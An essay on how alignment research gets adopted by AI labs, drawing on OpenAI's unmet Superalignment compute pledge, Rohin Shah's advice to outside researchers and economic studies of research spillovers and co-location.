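Safety teams also have to compete for computing power. In early 2025 Shah wrote that a lack of computing power wasn't holding back any of his team's projects. The Superalignment team at OpenAI had a very different experience.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised its superalignment effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the effort with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

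*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The company might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it while the team's share of total computing power shrank sharply. If OpenAI had secured 100 units a year and its supply doubled annually, it would have 800 units in the fourth year. A team with 20 units a year would then have 2.5% of the total, and a team with 5 units would have about 0.6%.

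Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. The team, which had about 25 people at the end, still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

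Five sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI soon reinstated Altman, and Sutskever never returned to work there. Sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for more computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

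In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share would still be consistent with a promise to deliver most of the total in the fourth year, because more than three years remained when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it hadn't published how it calculated the total.

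When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also complained that the team had too little say over OpenAI's work, Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. But in a parting message quoted by Goldman (2024), he told OpenAI's staff that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

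Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work on making future ones safe. The passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. Some may have shared a grievance over how the company had treated the team, and Leike later joined a competitor, Anthropic. But the sources agreed on the basic point, which makes it credible that the team got far less than 20% during its short existence.

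The dispute also suggests that co-location helps some kinds of research more than others. Superalignment mainly studied how to control systems that didn't exist yet, so little of its work applied to OpenAI's next release. The instruction hierarchy fixed a weakness in products OpenAI was already selling, and reached users within months.

### What makes outside work usable

Shah also told 80,000 Hours that outside researchers who want a company to use their work soon should think of the labs as apathetic, though many outsiders see them as adversaries. He believes the companies care about safety, but their staff are busy and can make only a few changes. He advised anyone proposing a change to explain exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else the company needs.

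The simplest step is to ask someone at the company, before starting the work, whether it would be useful. Shah gets too many emails to answer most of them properly, but he thought most of the people who report to him would be fairly happy to talk.

Researchers who ask first can learn that a company isn't interested in the problem yet. A year or two before the interview, researchers were presenting jailbreaks as evidence that labs couldn't align their models. At Google DeepMind, Shah said, "we hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because the company didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. By late 2025 it was trying to stop them and wanted research on defences. A defence published in 2023 might therefore have taken a long time to be adopted even if Google's staff had read the paper straight away.

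Shah recommends offering either a solution or a way to measure the problem. Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are relatively easy to adopt. Google can try adding a dataset to Gemini's post-training, for example, but may have to drop it if the model gets worse at something unrelated. A dataset would be more persuasive if its creators showed that it improves safety without harming the three other measures it seems most likely to affect.

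Researchers usually test whether a method solves its intended problem. A company also needs to know how much computation the method requires, how long users will have to wait and how hard it will be to build. A safeguard that connects the model's internals to the software around it may require several teams to work together. A separate monitor that alerts staff to suspicious behaviour is easier to introduce.

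Shah also advises researchers to try the simplest method first and to try it properly. Academia rewards new and complicated methods, and researchers don't always put enough work into the standard method they use for comparison, which can make a new method look better than it is. A company that adopted it would have to maintain a more complicated system, perhaps for no benefit.

If outsiders follow this advice and study only problems that companies already want to solve, they will be less likely to find problems that companies have missed or would prefer to ignore. The advice also reflects the needs of one lab at one time, and Shah limited it to people who want a company to use their research right away.

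Theorists have the hardest time getting their work adopted. Shah thinks companies are unlikely to use most research that only improves understanding of a problem, unless the problem is one of their main concerns. He still thinks people should do such research, because it may lead to better solutions later. He says an outside group's framework shaped how he thinks about evaluating model monitoring.

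## What studies of other industries show about research done close to production

Nobody has assigned alignment projects to labs and universities at random, so any difference in how quickly their work gets used may come from the kinds of projects each chooses. Economists who study innovation in medicine or electronics face the same problem, and some have found ways around it. Their studies test parts of the arguments that working close to production speeds adoption and that it makes companies slower to publish, though they don't cover frontier labs.

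### The same discovery made twice

If inventors use companies' papers more often than universities', the reason may be that they trust companies more or that companies study more practical subjects. Bikard (2018) separated these explanations in *Made in academia* by finding discoveries that a university team and a company team had each made at about the same time.

In one case, researchers at Rockefeller University in New York and at Millennium Pharmaceuticals in Massachusetts both published papers showing that a mutation in the receptor for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, explained why certain diabetic mice were obese. An inventor who needed that fact could cite either paper. When X-Ceptor, a San Diego company, patented a treatment for obesity and other diseases, its inventors cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

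One such choice proves little, but if inventors consistently prefer the company's paper across many pairs, the quality of the idea can't explain the preference, because both papers in a pair report the same idea. Bikard also made the comparison within each patent, so differences in how widely inventors read don't affect it.

To find these twins, he relied on scientists' habit of citing two papers side by side when they think both teams deserve credit. He started with the references in 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals and selected pairs of papers that shared no authors and came out no more than a calendar year apart. More than half the articles that cited either paper had to cite both, always next to each other. Only 720 pairs met these criteria, and 49 of those matched a university with a company. Because some of the 49 overlapped, they covered 39 discoveries described in 90 papers.

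The twin papers were published an average of 2.2 months apart, and 24 of the 39 sets appeared back to back in the same journal. Bikard also had postdoctoral researchers compare the papers without knowing who wrote them. The academic papers were more detailed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in clarity, sophistication or practical emphasis.

Bikard then examined 479 patents that cited at least one twin within five years of the discovery. In 43% of cases, the inventors cited both papers. When they cited only one, they were twice as likely to choose the company's. Bikard's main estimate, which adjusts for differences such as the papers' country and style, is that university papers received 23% fewer citations than their company twins. The gap was smaller before the adjustment, with inventors citing 74% of the company papers they could have cited and 62% of the academic ones.

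The result held when Bikard excluded patents whose inventors had ever written a paper with one of the scientists, and even for papers from the most prestigious universities. In interviews, industry scientists told him they doubted that academic findings would hold up when repeated. Bikard doesn't claim they were wrong, and if academic papers are less reliable, giving them less attention could be a good strategy.

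Bikard's result indirectly supports the hypothesis that co-location speeds adoption. He excluded patents from the organisations that made each discovery, so he measured how readily inventors use research from other organisations. His result suggests that engineers at Google would be more likely to use a method from OpenAI than the same method from Berkeley. It doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI's own engineers would use the method, and co-location should matter most for them.

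The shortage of attention probably applies to AI too, since Shah described busy staff who can make only a few changes at once. The doubts about reliability may apply less, because a lab can often test a published training method on a small model much faster than a drug company can repeat an experiment on mice. But academics can rarely show that their methods work on a frontier model, which gives labs another reason for scepticism. Even so, Mistral used Stanford's DPO within about six months of its publication.

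Repeating Bikard's study for alignment would require a different measure of use, because a lab can train a model with a published method without patenting anything or citing the paper. It would also require many more pairs of twin papers. The two papers on sparse autoencoders are close to being twins, but one pair isn't enough for an estimate. When a lab withholds its paper, researchers can't match it with the university's version.

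A university's location may also affect whether companies notice its research. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Bikard and Marx (2017) tracked patent citations to about 10 million academic articles and found that firms gave disproportionate attention to discoveries from industry hubs. Academic research from those places was also better and more applied. Stanford and Berkeley are close to several AI labs, so DPO's quick adoption may not indicate how readily labs would adopt a method from a more distant university.

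### Laboratories that had to move

Researchers often choose to work near people they already want to collaborate with, so collaboration between neighbours doesn't show that proximity caused it. Asbestos removal on the Jussieu campus in Paris took away much of that choice. From 1997, laboratories moved in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) combines records of laboratories' locations with 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Over that period, laboratory moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248 pairs. The paper compares how often each pair collaborated before and after its move, and allows for changes among other pairs over the same years. This removes the effect of any lasting reason for two laboratories to work together, such as a shared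 subject.

Sharing a building made two laboratories about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. Still, only 0.4% of all pairs wrote a paper together in a given year. Moving apart had no significant effect on collaboration. Catalini suggests this is because closeness mainly helps people find collaborators, and once they know each other they can work together at a distance.

In a randomised experiment that Catalini cites, scientists at one university were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together after being put in the same room for a 90-minute session.

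The moves also changed what the laboratories studied. Laboratories in the same building came to work on more similar topics and cite more of the same research, and this held when Catalini excluded their joint papers. Laboratories that moved apart became less similar. Laboratories that shared a building were also 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter.

These results support part of the explanation for why co-location might speed adoption. An alignment researcher who works near the post-training team is more likely to start a project with them and to work on problems they care about. That should make the research easier to use, but it could also draw researchers away from risks that don't affect the next release.

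However, Catalini measured papers, and a joint paper may never affect a product. The laboratories were also on the same academic campus, while the barrier between a university and an AI lab is mostly access. A Google DeepMind researcher in London can work on the same model as a colleague in California, but a Berkeley professor can't, even though the professor is much closer to that colleague.

The finding about separation probably applies only partly to AI labs. Someone who leaves OpenAI may keep their friends there but loses access to its models and may be unable to discuss what they know. Fellowships look more promising, because a few months with a mentor could be enough to start a lasting collaboration. But Catalini cautions that short periods together may be less effective than the longer ones he studied.

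Moving closer to some people can also mean working less with others. During the relocations, the share of the laboratories' collaborators who came from the same building rose by 1.55 percentage points, but the share from elsewhere on the Jussieu campus fell by 3.65 points, so the share from other Jussieu laboratories fell by 2.1 points overall. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of pairs, because other changes during those years could have contributed. If the same happens in alignment, a researcher who moves from Berkeley to Anthropic may work more with its post-training team but less with academics.

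### How long academic research takes to reach a product

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, gives a benchmark for the time between academic research and commercial use. He collected data from research executives at 76 major American firms in seven industries to find out which of the products and processes the firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been impossible, or delayed by at least a year, without academic research from the previous 15 years.

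About 11% of the new products and 9% of the new processes met that test. On average, seven years passed between the last academic finding the firm needed and the first commercial use.

| Industry | Share of new products that depended on recent academic research | Average lag in years, products and processes |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 7.0 |
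| Electrical equipment | 6% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | – |
| Average | 11% | 7.0 |

DPO's lag of about six months is far shorter than any of these averages. Learning from human preferences had a lag of 55 months, which is closer to Mansfield's range. Mansfield's seven years is a poor forecast for AI because a new drug has to go through clinical trials and a new metal may need a new factory, while AI labs release models several times a year and can change their post-training for each one.

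Larger firms tended to take longer, with each extra billion dollars of annual sales associated with a lag about four and a half months longer. The same pattern might hold at AI labs, where one possible cause is the kind of long list of requirements that Shah describes for Gemini. But today's labs are too different from these firms for the four-and-a-half-month figure to apply.

Mansfield's data have some of the same problems as the dates for alignment techniques. They leave out academic findings that no firm ever used, the 15-year limit excludes the slowest successes, and some firms could only estimate their dates. Mansfield (1998) repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994 and found very similar shares of products and processes. AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of that update, reports that the lag had become significantly shorter.

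Mansfield's survey doesn't favour either hypothesis. It has no comparable lag for research the firms did themselves, so it can't show whether working in-house was faster. It also can't show whether firms publish late, because Mansfield measured the lag from the academic finding.

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) come closer to a comparison, using citations to scientific papers. The most common delay before a citation averaged about three years between universities and firms, and 3.3 years between one firm and another. Academic science therefore seems to spread at least as fast as company science, which is weak evidence against an advantage for company research. But a citation doesn't show that the research was used in a product, and the figure for firms measures how quickly research reaches other companies rather than the company that did it.

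The firms in Mansfield's study also estimated that, without the academic research, the products and processes that depended on it would have taken at least nine years longer to develop on average. He thought this was largely because companies had little incentive to do such research themselves, since it often seemed of little direct use to them and they often couldn't capture the benefits even when it was useful. The same may be true of alignment research on systems that no lab expects to sell soon. If no company would do the work, university research may be the fastest route to a product even if it takes years.

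### What companies do when rivals use their research

A company that publishes its research may help its competitors. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studied how companies respond, using 800,000 corporate papers from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

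In an earlier version of the study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined 3,807 listed American manufacturers. They measured a firm's use of its own research by how often its patents cited its papers. They measured rivals' use by citations from other firms' patents, giving more weight to firms that sold similar products. They then related these citations to the number of papers the firm published two years later, comparing each firm with itself over time.

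Their estimates imply that a firm published about 5% fewer papers when rivals' citations to its research doubled, and about 5% more when its own patents' citations to that research doubled.

The simple comparison could understate the effect of rivals, because when a subject becomes promising, a company may publish more about it while its rivals make more use of those papers. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in tax credits, which make research cheaper for rivals without making a subject more promising. With this adjustment, a doubling of rivals' citations was associated with about 10% fewer papers from the company. Arora and colleagues still don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

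Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is a well-known example of the trade-off. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com benefited from many of its discoveries, but Xerox made enough from others, such as the laser printer, to recover its investment, at least for a time.

Companies can't easily avoid the problem by publishing only what they use themselves, because that research tends to be useful to their competitors too. Papers that a firm's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms, compared with 0.1 for the rest.

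This favours the hypothesis that labs publish techniques late, at least when the techniques have commercial value. It suggests a motive for policies such as Google DeepMind's embargo. But Arora and colleagues didn't track delays, and they measured research by counting papers, so a fall could mean that a firm did less research or that it kept more of it private. A frontier lab needs research for its next model, so it seems more likely to keep doing the work and publish less of it.

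AI labs may have a stronger incentive than manufacturers to keep their research secret. A manufacturer can publish the science behind a product and patent the product itself. A patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, because outsiders often can't tell how a competitor trained its model. For the same reason, patent citations would miss most cases where one AI lab uses another's research.

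Safety research is a partial exception, because a lab can benefit when competitors use its methods. If one company's model caused a disaster, governments might restrict every company. Anthropic waived its copyright on Claude's constitution and supported research that made inoculation prompting public, which suggests it doesn't see rivals' use only as a loss. The findings of Arora and colleagues should therefore apply better to methods like RLHF, which also make a model more useful, than to a test for whether a model will sabotage its developer.
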